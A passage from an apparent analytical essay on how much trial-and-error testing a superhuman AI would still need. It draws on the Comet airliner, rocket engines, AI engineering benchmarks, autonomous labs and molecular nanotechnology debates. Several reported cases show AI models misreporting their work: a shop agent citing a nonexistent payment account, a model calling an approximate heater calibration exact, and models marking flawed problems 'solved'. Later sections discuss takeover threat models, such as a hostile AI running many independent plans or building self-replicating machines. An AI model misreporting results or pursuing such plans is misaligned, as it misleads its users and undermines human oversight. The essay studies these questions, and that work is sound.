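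Government scientists at Farnborough then put another Comet in a water tank and repeatedly pressurised its cabin. The cabin burst after about 3,000 pressure cycles, including its real flights. De Havilland's test section had lasted five times as long because the engineers had already used it for a strength test. The high pressure in that test had permanently stretched the metal around the window corners. When the engineers released the pressure, the surrounding metal compressed those spots, which made them more resistant to cracking. The planes that carried passengers had not been strengthened this way.

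How much a passed test should reassure an engineer depends on how likely a faulty part was to fail it. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a part is faulty, and the test catches 80% of faults and never rejects a good part. After a pass, the chance of a fault is

(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8) ≈ 5%.

If the test can't detect faults, the chance of a fault is still 20% after a pass. An engineer who thinks the test is perfect will put that chance at zero. The Comet test was almost as uninformative, because it had strengthened the spots most likely to crack.

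A superhuman AI might well have seen the problem. Manufacturers already blasted springs with small metal shot to make them last longer by leaving the surface under compression, so the necessary fact was on record. An AI could have listed every difference between the test section and a flying aircraft and considered which might matter. Testing a second section straight from the factory would have cost far less than two airliners. Testing several would have been better still, since supposedly identical Comets lasted from 900 to 3,000 cycles.

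### Errors by current AI in engineering design

Current models can do a lot of engineering, but not reliably. *PhysDesignBench* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 combinations of model and agent software on 26 design tasks, mostly for chips that guide light. The agents usually had about two hours and a limited number of simulated trials for each task. The best three combinations, including the one with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, each passed five tasks. On the 16 open-ended tasks, 70 of the 176 final designs were ineligible, for example because they broke a rule about geometry, wiring or heat. GPT-6 Astra's final designs were all valid, but only two of the 16 met their performance targets.

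Most of these failures would not have been costly errors at a firm. For example, GPT-6 Astra got error reports on 148 of its trial designs in the open-ended tasks, but nobody had built them. Google's Gemini 4 Argon made a more worrying mistake. It calibrated a heater separately and described the result as exact, although the simulation included 30 heat sources that warmed each other. An engineer who believed that description might have skipped a test. All the grading took place in simulation, so a design that passed might still have failed once built.

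Models do better at routine mechanics. In *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry*, Gerstmayr, Weyrer and colleagues (2026) asked models to turn written descriptions of machines into working simulations. The best model succeeded on 91.4% of the tasks with only rigid parts, but tasks with flexible parts were considerably harder. If a project needed ten rigid-part simulations and the errors were independent, all ten would be right about 41% of the time.

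A model may also notice that something is wrong and fail to report it properly. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) made 30 mechanics problems physically impossible by changing one number or assumption in each, then gave them to 14 models. In one problem, a beam rests on a bed that can push up but not pull down. The loads lift the beam's left end by about 3.5 millimetres, but the problem states that a gauge there measured downward movement. Each reply had to end with "solved" or "cannot solve".

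GPT-6 Astra and two other models rejected all 30 problems. Three other recent models failed to reject the problem in 12 of their 90 replies. In 11 of those 12, the model pointed out the flaw and answered a corrected version, but still reported the original as "solved". Software that read only the final status would miss the warning. In a later run, the researchers replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect. Claude Opus 5 then rejected all 30 problems, compared with 12 under the original wording, but three of the four models they retested solved fewer of the valid problems. Improving the answer format may prevent more errors of this type than improving the model's reasoning.

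### Errors by current AI in shops, cafés and robotics

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) put a Claude model in charge of a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. Anthropic reports that in the first phase, the model quoted prices for tungsten cubes without looking up what they cost, and sold them at a loss. For a time, it also told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. After an employee questioned its discounts, it announced it would end them, but brought them back within days.

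The second phase used newer models and better tools, and weeks with losses became rare. One of the most useful changes was requiring the model to check prices and delivery times before answering a request. Prices went up and waits got longer, but both became more realistic. Anthropic also added a second AI as a manager, which approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused. The manager was a poor backup, like a second pump that shares dirty oil with the first. The company thinks it shared many of the shopkeeper's blind spots because both ran on the same underlying model.

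In April 2026 Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the shop, opened a café in Stockholm run by Mona, an agent based on Google's Gemini. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account, in which Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook them, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. If Mona had asked the staff before ordering, it would have learned that they couldn't cook eggs. The staff's knowledge then prevented a worse error.

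Mona also set up the electricity and internet and obtained a permit for outdoor seating. But it ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that one of Andon's staff suggested Mona forgot its past orders once they no longer fitted in the text it could process at one time. By November the café was still making fewer than ten sales on most days, according to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026). That isn't necessarily Mona's fault, since plenty of cafés run by people also fail.

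Robotics shows how uneven AI's abilities can be. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.7 to program a robot dog. It finished four tasks, including connecting to the camera, in under ten minutes. In 2025, the same tasks had taken a team of non-experts about three hours with help from an earlier Claude model, and a team without AI about six. But neither Opus 4.7's program nor the 2025 teams' programs could steer a beach ball back to its starting point. People did it by hand after some practice, watching the ball and correcting each push. One of the researchers, who had more robotics experience, later wrote a program that worked.

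These errors come from systems much less capable than a merely superhuman AI, and many have become rarer with better models or procedures. Few of them happened because a fact was hard to get. For example, the price of tungsten was on the internet, and the staff knew there was no stove.

### Whether better reasoning makes the errors disappear

In *Superintelligent AI will make mistakes*, the blogger juggins argues that AI will keep making errors however capable it becomes, because there is always a harder problem and it will attempt things it cannot yet do reliably. People learn practical skills by trial and error, and mostly write down the theory afterwards. If an AI does something radically new, it won't have anyone's past failures to learn from.

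The history of bridges fits this argument. By 1940 engineers had become much better at building suspension bridges that rarely fell down, and they used that skill to take on the harder task of making them longer and thinner. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State had an unusually slender deck, which twisted apart in a moderate wind four months after the bridge opened.

One commenter on the essay replied that mistakes would almost completely disappear above some very high level of intelligence, mainly because such an AI could base its plans on accurate simulations. Another suggested that existing knowledge may already determine how to do many things that nobody has tried. The first argument is convincing for any fixed task, such as building ordinary bridges, which an AI that kept improving would eventually do with almost no errors. It is less convincing if people keep asking the AI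 for harder things, and engine makers, for example, have good reasons to ask for engines that run hotter.

But an AI doesn't have to work at the limit of its ability. Bridge designers before Tacoma Narrows didn't realise how far they had moved from safe designs, whereas a well-calibrated AI would notice its confidence falling and could test a scale model in a wind tunnel. Such an AI would attempt difficult things and fail at many of them, but mostly in tests. So juggins is probably right that failures will continue, but we can't conclude from this how many will be costly.

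### Whether mistakes make an AI safer

Some readers took the essay to mean that a fallible AI would be less dangerous. juggins replied that it would be more dangerous, because it could harm people by accident as well as on purpose. An AI's plan to kill people might fail at first, but juggins thinks the AI would soon be able to kill them reliably. People also might not recognise its mistakes in time to step in. juggins does mention one milder possibility, that an AI which knew it could destroy itself by accident might refuse some requests.

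Another reader pointed out that a hostile AI might need only one of many plans to work. Compounding then favours the AI. If it could try 100 independent plans, each with a 5% chance of success, it would have a 99.4% chance of at least one success. This assumes that early failures don't alert anyone, which is doubtful for plans in the physical world. Trying all the plans at once would work better, but the AI would then need the resources for 100 plans.

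In *The first AGI may be a good engineer but bad strategist*, Lee (2024) suggests that training may produce an AI that is better at engineering than at strategy, because companies can check whether an engine works but would have to wait years to see whether a long-term strategy was wise. Lee thinks this would give people a better chance of controlling the AI, but it would not make the AI safe. An AI that could build self-replicating machines might need very little strategy to take over. It might also build a wiser successor and mistakenly give it goals that people don't share. In a comment on the post, Seth Herd suggests that a bungled takeover attempt might alert people in time to prevent a second one, but he considers this moderately unlikely.

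The kind of mistake an AI makes matters more here than the number of mistakes. People are safer if a hostile AI misjudges how they will respond to its plans, but they are in more danger if an obedient AI misjudges what will happen inside a reactor they asked it to build. In the reactor case, the tests that protect the firm's money also protect people nearby.

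## How quickly an AI could run the experiments it needs

An AI that tests a turbine blade before anyone builds the engine will avoid most costly errors, but it still has to wait 300 hours for the furnace test to finish. The total delay depends on how many tests the AI needs, how many it can run at once and how long each one takes.

*Wouldn't a superintelligence be slowed down by the need to do physical experiments?*, a short online answer, says experiments might be the limiting factor for an AI that reasons millions of times faster than people. But people often learn much less from an experiment than they could, so an AI might need fewer of them. It could also run many in parallel, or compare all the technologies that would do a job and choose the one that needs the least testing. If the engine firm only wants to power a data centre, for example, the AI might advise it to buy ordinary gas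 turbines instead of using the new gas mixture. The firm's electricity might cost more, but it wouldn't have to test any blades.

### Ten tests for 1,024 explanations

Suppose the foundry's castings have started to crack, and the AI has worked out that one of the 1,024 bags of sand in the store contains an impurity. A technician who tests the bags one by one in random order will need about 512 tests on average.

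The AI can find the one contaminated bag among the 1,024 with ten tests. It numbers the bags from 0 to 1,023 and writes each number in binary with ten digits, each 0 or 1. For the first test, the technician mixes a pinch from every bag whose first digit is 1 and checks the mixture for the impurity. If the impurity is there, the bad bag's number starts with 1, and otherwise it starts with 0. The other nine tests reveal the other nine digits in the same way. No mixture depends on the result of another test, so the technician can run all ten at once and have the answer in the time one test takes.

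Nine yes-or-no tests have only 2⁹ = 512 possible sets of results, so they can't guarantee an answer when there are more than 512 possible explanations. Picking out one of n equally likely explanations takes about log₂ n such tests at best, so a million explanations could take as few as 20. Tests with more possible results can reduce the number further. If an instrument can distinguish 32 levels and the explanations spread evenly across them, two readings may be enough to pick out one of 32² = 1,024 explanations.

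These figures assume that each test splits the remaining explanations in half. A yes-or-no test with a chance p of a positive result provides, on average,

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. That is one bit if p is 50%, but only 0.08 bits if p is 1%. An AI that could run only tests of the second kind would need more than 120 of them on average. The most informative tests are therefore the ones whose results are hardest to predict, as long as the results are reliable. If a test gives the wrong answer one time in ten, it provides at most 0.53 bits, and the AI needs about 19 tests at best.

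The AI's list of explanations may also be wrong. If bags 3 and 5 are both bad, a mixture will test positive whenever either bag has a 1 in that position. The results will point to bag 7, even though that bag is clean. Testing bag 7 separately would expose the mistake, but the firm would have to wait for one more test. The impurity may also be too dilute to detect once the technician mixes it with clean sand from 511 other bags.

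### Small charges in the F-1 engine

Engineers can learn more from a test by provoking the failure they are worried about. Unstable combustion had wrecked several F-1 rocket engines, but it began unpredictably, so a smooth firing might just have been luck. Engineers relying on ordinary firings would need about 300 smooth ones in a row to be 95% confident that the risk of instability was below 1% per firing.

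The F-1 engineers instead set off a small explosive charge inside the running engine and timed how long the combustion took to settle. *Comprehensive Review of Liquid-Propellant Combustion Instabilities in F-1 Engines* (Oefelein and Yang, 1993) describes the standard charge as 13.5 grains of powder, less than a gram. The charge caused a pressure disturbance about as large as the average pressure in the chamber. According to *Combustion instability*, an archive of online posts, this method later became the standard test for rocket engines.

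Every such firing gave the engineers a number for comparing designs. In one early design, the oscillations never died away by themselves. When the engineers widened the fuel injection holes from 4.04 to 7.14 millimetres, the oscillations died away in 0.42 seconds on average. With 8.89-millimetre holes they took 0.20 seconds, though the times varied a lot from one firing to the next.

The charges also revealed a weakness that had not appeared in ordinary running. The version the engineers chose in June 1963 ran for a total of 11,040 seconds, or about three hours, without becoming unstable by itself, but it did not recover consistently after a charge went off.

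Even with such informative tests, the F-1 needed about 3,200 full-scale firings. About 2,000 of these were part of Project First, which solved the problem between 1962 and 1966. The engineers tried 14 patterns of injector holes and 15 arrangements of baffles, the metal dividers that separate groups of holes. NASA's *Solving Combustion Instability and Saving America's First Trips to the Moon* reports that 65 of the finished engines flew on 13 Saturn V rockets without instability.

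A superhuman AI would probably have needed fewer firings, but it is hard to say how many fewer. The engineers already used cheaper experiments, including a flat model of the chamber with transparent walls, but that model ran at too low a pressure to imitate the F-1 exactly. Three decades later, Oefelein and Yang still considered full-scale test data the most reliable guide for designers.

Accepting a less efficient engine would also have saved testing. The engineers tried a metal ring around the edge of the injector, which had cured instability in an earlier engine. With both the ring and baffles, combustion settled within 0.02 seconds in all 25 tests, but the engine gave about 8% less thrust than required for each kilogram of propellant burned per second.

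### Waiting for one result before the next test

Suppose the engine firm wants to know the highest temperature at which a new blade coating survives for 300 hours. The furnace has 1,024 settings, and the AI knows that the coating survives the lowest. Each furnace test shows only whether the coating survives at one setting, so the method used for the bags of sand doesn't work. The AI can find the answer in ten tests by repeatedly testing the middle of the remaining range, but it has to wait for the result of each test before choosing the next setting.

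With more furnaces, the firm can finish sooner by testing several samples in each round:

| Rounds | Samples in each round | Total samples | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 125 days |
| 5 | 3 | 15 | 62.5 days |
| 2 | 31 | 62 | 25 days |
| 1 | 1,023 | 1,023 | 12.5 days |

Five extra samples halve the time, but further savings take many more samples. Adding furnaces can't get the time below 12.5 days, because a single test takes 300 hours of heating. Those hours are also serial time, since they have to run one after another.

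How much engineers can shorten a test depends on what makes it slow. To test a metal for fatigue, they load and unload it repeatedly. Ten million cycles take about six days at 20 cycles a second, but only about eight minutes on an ultrasonic machine that runs at 20,000 cycles a second. However, the faster test can heat the metal and leaves almost no time for corrosion, so it may be good enough for a dry bracket but not for a turbine blade in hot gas.

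Heat speeds up many kinds of chemical ageing. By a common rule of thumb, the rate doubles with every 10 °C rise, so a plastic package kept at 55 °C for six and a half weeks ages about as much as it would in a year at 25 °C. This works only if the heat speeds up the same reactions that age the package on a shelf. Engineers can't raise the temperature much when testing a turbine blade, because it already runs close to its temperature limit.

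Growth and construction take a minimum amount of time. A bacterium that divides every 20 minutes needs about ten hours to produce a billion descendants. Builders usually judge concrete by its strength after 28 days. They often test a sample after seven days to predict that strength, and an AI with better data might predict it sooner. But builders still can't put the full load on the concrete until it is strong enough.

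A firm doesn't always have to finish a test before it uses the product. American aviation rules allow an airliner to carry passengers while the fatigue test on a complete airframe is still running, as long as no plane in service exceeds half as many cycles as the test airframe has completed. The test can then take years without delaying the first flight. This works because fatigue damage builds up slowly, but it wouldn't protect against a fault that appears on the first day.

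### Luuk's model of testing time

Luuk, whose Archimedes example came up earlier, also built a mathematical model of how much a better reasoner can save. A researcher in the model searches a pool of hypotheses and tests them one at a time. With probability β, the researcher picks the best useful hypothesis, and otherwise picks one at random. If a fraction r of the pool is useful, the chance that the next test succeeds is

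π(β) = β + (1 − β) r.

The advantage of a better chooser over a worse one is the ratio of their chances:

M = [β_high + (1 − β_high) r] / [β_low + (1 − β_low) r].

Suppose β is 0.9 for an AI and 0.1 for a human team, and 10% of the hypotheses are useful. The AI's chance of success on each test is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91, and the team's is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. On average, the AI needs 1.1 tests for each success and the team needs 5.3, so the AI is about 4.8 times as fast. If useful hypotheses are extremely rare, the advantage approaches 0.9/0.1, or nine times. However good the AI is, it needs at least one test for each success.

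Luuk then simulated longer searches, in which some hypotheses become testable only after others have succeeded. A test took one unit of time in the digital setting and 100 in the physical one. Both settings had nine useless hypotheses for every real one. A perfect chooser, with β = 1, needed 9.4 time units to finish in the digital setting and 902 in the physical one.

Good choices still saved a lot of time. In the physical setting, a researcher with β = 0.9 finished 8.9 times as fast as one with β = 0.1. But a large advantage in the model mostly means that the weaker researcher is slow. In an easier search with no useless hypotheses, the better researcher was only 1.8 times as fast. Adding three useless hypotheses for every real one raised that ratio to 7.5 by slowing the weaker researcher much more than the better one, whose time rose only from 12 steps to 13.

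The figure of 902 depends heavily on the length of a physical test, which Luuk fixed in advance at 100 units. The perfect chooser spent about nine tests' worth of time in each setting, which comes to about 900 units for physical tests. The same search would take about nine days if a physical test took a day, or nine years if it took a year. Luuk expects major breakthroughs to take months or years, based on how long real experiments take. The model's fixed test length would no longer hold if an AI found a faster way to age metal.

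In the model, reasoning also can't replace a test. An AI that chooses perfectly always knows which hypothesis is best, but it must still use 100 units to confirm each one. By the usual value-of-information calculation, a test that is certain to confirm what the AI already believes is worth nothing. Luuk acknowledges that the model leaves out knowledge gained by reasoning alone and that no real AI could choose perfectly. So although the model overestimates how well an AI can choose, it also underestimates what the AI can do with a good choice.

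Each test in the model also covers only one hypothesis, whereas testing the first mixture of sand checked 512 bags at once. The model does show that better choices can't reduce the delay much further once nearly every test succeeds. After that, an AI has to shorten the tests, run them in parallel or do without them.

### Amodei on the returns to intelligence

In the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compares adding intelligence to hiring more pilots for an air force, which doesn't help much if the air force has run out of planes. He imagines millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, and asks what would run out first if intelligence were that plentiful.

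He suggests five limits: the speed of the outside world, missing data, chaos and complexity, human rules and habits, and the laws of physics. Like Kelly, he argues that experiments take time and often have to be done one after another, so a major project such as curing a cancer may take a minimum amount of time, however intelligent the AI is.

But Amodei expects AI to get around many of these limits eventually. It might invent a way to learn from cells in a dish what scientists now learn from live animals, or help build a better instrument. He also thinks the most important discoveries in biology could come at least ten times as fast if there were many more talented researchers. One of his examples is CRISPR. Scientists had known about this bacterial system since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

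The CRISPR example supports Amodei only partly, because biologists spent some of those years on experiments that showed how the bacterial system worked. An AI in 1990 might have seen that the system was worth studying, but it would still have needed many of those experiments. His stronger point is that most such discoveries don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue many in parallel.

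In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a LessWrong discussion of Amodei's essay, one commenter doubts anyone can be confident that there is no way to speed up or avoid most of the bottlenecks it describes. Another objection there is that Amodei neglects AI far more capable than the one he describes, with far more computing power. Amodei addresses this in a footnote, where he says he expects AI to keep getting smarter quickly but thinks the extra intelligence will matter less and less as other limits take over.

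Both sides agree that AI could get around some of the limits, and they mainly disagree about how many and how soon. The answer probably depends on the limit. A smarter AI could find ways to use fewer animals or to age metal faster, but it would have to test whether the new method gave accurate results. To check a faster ageing test, engineers might have to compare its results with parts that had aged at the normal speed.

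### A-Lab and the dispute over its materials

Automated laboratories can remove much of the waiting between experiments. A robot can work 168 hours a week instead of 40. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example, A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. A-Lab used powders to try to make 58 compounds that calculations had predicted to be stable. Robots mixed the ingredients, heated them in one of four furnaces, ground up the product and measured how it scattered X-rays. Software then determined whether the attempt had worked and, if not, selected what to try next.

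In 17 days A-Lab tried 355 recipes, or about 21 a day, and reported making 41 of the 58 compounds. Most of the successful recipes came from models trained on published work. A-Lab also recorded which ingredients reacted with each other and what they produced, so it could skip new recipes that would lead to products it had already seen. This cut the number of possible recipes by up to 80%, a kind of reduction that Luuk's model leaves out.

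*Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) re-examined the results and concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. It found the automatic analysis of the X-ray data unreliable, and judged that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known materials in which certain atoms were mixed at random, whereas the predictions had put each type of atom in its own position.

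In a later *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explained that by "new" they had meant new to A-Lab's software, not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound because it had been in the training data and checked the other 40 successes by hand, confirming 36 and finding four inconclusive. They gave up the claim of novelty but still maintained that A-Lab had made most of its targets.

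A wrong measurement does extra harm in an automated laboratory because the software uses it to choose the next experiment. A-Lab stopped working on a compound once X-ray analysis indicated that the compound made up most of the sample. If the analysis was wrong, A-Lab stopped too early, and faster robots would not have prevented the mistake.

### GPT-5 and the price of a protein

In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a much larger experiment, in which OpenAI's GPT-5 looked for a cheaper way to make proteins without living cells (Smith, Wong and colleagues, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*). The method combines DNA, a mixture of chemicals and the contents of broken-up bacteria. GPT-5 designed experiments for plates of 384 tiny wells, with each plate testing 78 mixtures four times. Ginkgo's robots filled the wells and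 measured how much of a fluorescent protein each one produced, and GPT-5 used the results to plan the next round.

The six rounds took six months and covered 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates. The team also gives a larger total of 36,000 mixtures on more than 580 plates, and OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) repeats that total. The best mixture cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the $698 that Olsen and colleagues reported in 2025. The team did not test the older mixture alongside its own, so differences between the two laboratories may account for part of the gap.

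The mixtures usually needed 20 hours to produce the protein, so six consecutive rounds took 120 hours of incubation, or five days out of six months. The rest of the time went to tasks such as preparing ingredients, waiting for busy machines and fixing problems with the procedure. More robots and better planning could shorten most of that, so a similar project might take weeks instead of months, even if the reactions took just as long.

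Besides loading the machines, Ginkgo's staff wrote the robots' instructions, bought ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested, and changed some of the solutions because the robots couldn't dispense them accurately. Before the fourth round, they improved the DNA and the bacterial extract, and GPT-5 got internet access and a copy of the paper by Olsen and colleagues. Results then improved sharply, but nobody can tell how much each change contributed, because the team made them all at about the same time.

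GPT-5's own errors cost little, as only two of the 480 plates had serious design flaws. On one, it added too much liquid to the wells, and on the other, a unit conversion error left only two sugars in the wells. Software had checked every plate beforehand for instructions that the robots couldn't carry out. The team updated the check after the first mistake, but the second was of a different kind.

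It is less clear how far the result applies to other proteins. The team tried one of its best mixtures on 12 others, and only six appeared in large enough amounts to detect with a standard laboratory method. Each new protein may need some testing, although an AI could start from mixtures that have already worked.

### Results from autumn 2026

Google has since built a system in which AI agents design molecules, run experiments on a liquid-handling robot and revise their plans. *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (张, 2026) reports that the software keeps a virtual copy of the workbench, including the position of the robot's arm and the amount of liquid in each well. It uses this copy to check for collisions and empty containers before the robot moves.

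In one search, Google's system wrongly identified a molecule as an improvement. A control experiment showed that the molecule did not recognise its target. The system then changed its design rules, and the next round produced better results. A-Lab's software had no such check to catch a false success. Google calls its system a research prototype, and scientists still review its designs and supervise the robot.

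Other laboratories are automating more of the scientific process. Chalmers' *Från hypotes och experiment till nya upptäckter* (2026) describes a robot scientist that forms hypotheses about baker's yeast, proposes experiments and learns from the results. Attwood's *Nottingham develops self-driving laboratory for advanced materials discovery* (2026) reports on a British laboratory that combines robots and AI to look for new materials. Sisson's *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (2026) describes robots that work around the clock on problems from battery chemistry to cancer therapies.

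Most of these experiments suit robots because they are small and produce results within hours or days. A robot can test thousands of mixtures on plastic plates, but a jet engine is too large to test this way. An automated laboratory would mainly speed up the engine firm's first stage of testing, which uses slivers of alloy.

### Rentosertib and the length of drug trials

AI has shortened the search for some drugs much more than it has shortened the trials. Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a drug for a disease that gradually scars the lungs. The company says it took about 18 months to go from choosing a biological target to selecting a candidate drug. An early trial then followed 71 patients for 12 weeks. A drug normally also has to pass a Phase 3 trial, a much larger test on patients, before it is approved. Luuk estimates that making a new drug molecule takes days to weeks,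 testing it for toxicity takes weeks to months, and clinical trials take years.

Trials of drugs for this disease usually track each patient's breathing for about a year, because the lungs get worse slowly and the rate varies from person to person. Following hundreds of patients at once makes the result more precise but doesn't shorten the year. AI might speed up the rest of the process by finding suitable patients, checking records and preparing the application for approval. Amodei also blames some of the delay in clinical trials on unnecessary bureaucracy, which governments could reduce without AI.

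A blood test that predicted after one month how a patient's lungs would change over a year could make later trials much shorter. But researchers would first have to follow some patients for the full year to show that the predictions were right.

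## Building molecular machines without trial and error

Drug trials take years partly because lungs change slowly, but molecules react in a tiny fraction of a second. An AI designing machines out of a few thousand atoms would not wait long for the reactions themselves. Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, could design such machines from existing knowledge and get them working with few or no experiments. His critics have responded in unusual detail.

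Molecular machines are possible, because living cells are full of them. The protein kinesin carries cargo along fibres inside nerve cells, taking up to 200 steps a second. Ribosomes follow genetic instructions to join amino acids into proteins. The dispute is about whether an AI could design new machines of this size without first building and testing many that fail.

### Drexler's proposal

Chemists usually make molecules by mixing ingredients and letting them collide at random. In *Nanosystems* (1992), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed *mechanosynthesis*, in which a tiny arm presses a reactive molecule against the exact spot where it should bond. According to GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, the arm would position molecules to within about 0.1 nanometres, less than the distance between two bonded carbon atoms. A *nanofactory* containing huge numbers of these arms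 would turn simple chemicals into whatever object a data file described, possibly including another nanofactory.

Drexler favoured stiff, diamond-like materials because heat makes small objects jiggle. The typical size of the jiggle is

σ = √(k_B T / k),

where k_B T is the thermal energy and k is the arm's stiffness. At room temperature, an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre wobbles by about 0.02 nanometres, which is accurate enough. An arm 100 times softer wobbles by 0.2 nanometres and could bond its cargo to the wrong atom.

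*Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that Drexler picked designs that were easy to analyse. His computer designs used sliding diamond rods because in 1992 he could calculate their behaviour more easily than that of electronics. The nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas later designed an artificial red blood cell on paper, a pressurised tank a thousandth of a millimetre wide that would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of real cells.

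Rintamaki, in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, finds that Drexler's mathematics works well enough to be interesting, but that researchers have published only a handful of relevant experiments. The chemist Richard Smalley doubted the basic idea, arguing that an arm could not control a reaction without a large, carefully shaped group of atoms around it, which would make it very like an enzyme.

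### Ten months with a diamond surface

titotal's *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023) describes how Freitas and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle began working together in the early 2000s to build a nanofactory, and hoped to have commercial ones by 2030. The first task was to put two carbon atoms on a diamond surface. An arm small enough to do this can't grip the carbon pair by friction, so it has to bond to the pair and then break that bond, which titotal compares to laying bricks by gluing your hand to each one.

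The collaboration calculated that lowering the pair onto the surface would release about 3 electronvolts. Pulling the tip away and leaving the pair behind would take about 5, while pulling the pair back up would take only about 3. In a simulation with germanium atoms in the tip, the pair stayed on the surface in one attempt out of five. In a later, more detailed simulation, it stayed every time, which titotal finds hard to believe.

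Nobody found out which simulation was right. Philip Moriarty's group at the University of Nottingham began experiments on diamond in 2008 and gave up after ten months, having obtained only a few blurry images of the surface. Without a clear image, they could not have told whether they had placed any atoms. On silicon, they could repair a damaged microscope tip by pushing it gently into the surface. Diamond was too hard for this, so they had to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and move it back. They went on to work with silicon instead and built a tiny mechanical switch.

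Yudkowsky argues in *Is Molecular Nanotechnology “Scientific”?* that anyone who calls a simulation of a molecular gear inaccurate must either know of a flaw in it or be inventing their own laws of physics. But when two simulations of the same tip disagree, a sceptic has good reason to doubt both without knowing where either went wrong. And the Nottingham experiments failed for a reason that the simulations didn't cover. A superhuman AI might have done better, since it could have looked up the hardness of diamond in a handbook and started with silicon instead.

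Other researchers have built simpler things. In 1990 IBM scientists spelled out the company's initials by sliding xenon atoms across a surface. Chemists have made molecular cars with a top speed of 300 nanometres an hour. At that speed, a car would take about eight years to cross a finger. Physics Today's *Nanomachine capable of simple protein assembly* (2013) describes a machine that joins a preloaded series of amino acids into a short chain, much less efficiently than a ribosome. But Moriarty told titotal in 2023 that nobody had yet used a microscope tip to assemble even a simple three-dimensional structure.

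### Yudkowsky's route through proteins

Yudkowsky proposes starting with proteins instead of diamond. Companies already make DNA to order, and cells or cell extracts can use it to make protein. In a version published in 2008, a superintelligence designs proteins that assemble themselves in a beaker into a primitive machine. The machine accepts instructions, perhaps as patterns of sound, and builds a better machine, which then builds an even better one. He repeated the idea in 2022 and called it a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do.

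The route avoids having to build the first arm atom by atom, because ribosomes can make its parts. *If Anyone Builds It* explains that proteins can also help build other materials, such as bone and wood. But weak forces hold a folded protein in shape, so a protein arm would wobble more than a diamond one. The early machines would have to make parts stiffer than their own, and nobody has shown how to do this for the machines Drexler described.

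### Hands and measurements

In *Contra EY*, the blogger Sokolsky objects that an AI would depend on slow human labor until it had its own machines. Sokolsky grants that people can build things fast when they can draw on decades of earlier work. Moderna made its first batch of COVID vaccine 45 days after scientists sequenced the virus. But it took 36 years to get from the first synthetic mRNA to a mass-produced vaccine, and at least 30 to turn LEDs from an experiment into useful lighting. Sokolsky therefore expects a new kind of molecular machine to take 30 years or more, however clever the AI is.

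For some of those decades researchers lacked money or the right idea, so we can't tell how long the manual lab work took. Lab work also depends less on human hands than it used to. By 2018 the biologist Dan Gibson's team had a prototype that received DNA sequences by email and made DNA, proteins or vaccines from them without human help. Work that had taken weeks or months took one or two days.

Faster hands would do less to fix a lack of measurements. In an online discussion in 2012, a biophysicist who worked on kinesin and similar motors said scientists could make small molecular parts, but putting them together depended on information that did not yet exist. In the biophysicist's account, a team makes progress until an experiment exposes an obstacle nobody foresaw, gets around it, and then hits another. An AI could not plan for these obstacles by simulating every atom, because even a computer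 a trillion times faster than all the world's computers combined would take decades. Another commenter replied that the necessary facts might already be scattered through the literature, but put the chance of this working below 10%.

*Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process*, a LessWrong post, compares molecular machines with electronics. An experienced engineer can design a complicated circuit board that works the first time, because other people have already measured how every chip on it behaves. Nobody has made such measurements for the parts of new molecular machines. The post argues that even 10,000 simultaneous attempts would probably fail, because the AI would have to learn from measurements of one set of molecules before designing the next.

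Another online exchange was about whether 10,000 of the smartest engineers could design working nanotechnology if they had perfect memories and a billion years to think, but only limited computing power and no useful experiments. One commenter guessed that they would have a 40% chance. The head of a company trying to build Drexler's machines said they would have no chance, just as they could spend a billion years thinking about how many fingers he was holding behind his back and still have to guess.

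Engineers don't always have to guess a missing fact, such as how many fingers someone is holding up, because they can sometimes choose a design that works whatever the answer is. A glove, for example, fits however many fingers are held up. The engineers would fail only if every promising design depended on some number they couldn't work out.

titotal adds that each stage must be accurate enough for the next. The AI has to predict how its proteins will fold and fit together, and then what the resulting machine will build. If the machine takes electrical instructions, the AI also has to predict its electrical properties, which may need the costly quantum calculations that make band gaps so hard to predict. titotal puts the chance that at least one step of Yudkowsky's plan would need extensive experiments above 99%. However, that figure covers a plan with several further steps after the machines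 exist, so it is not an estimate for the machines alone.

### Choosing an easier problem

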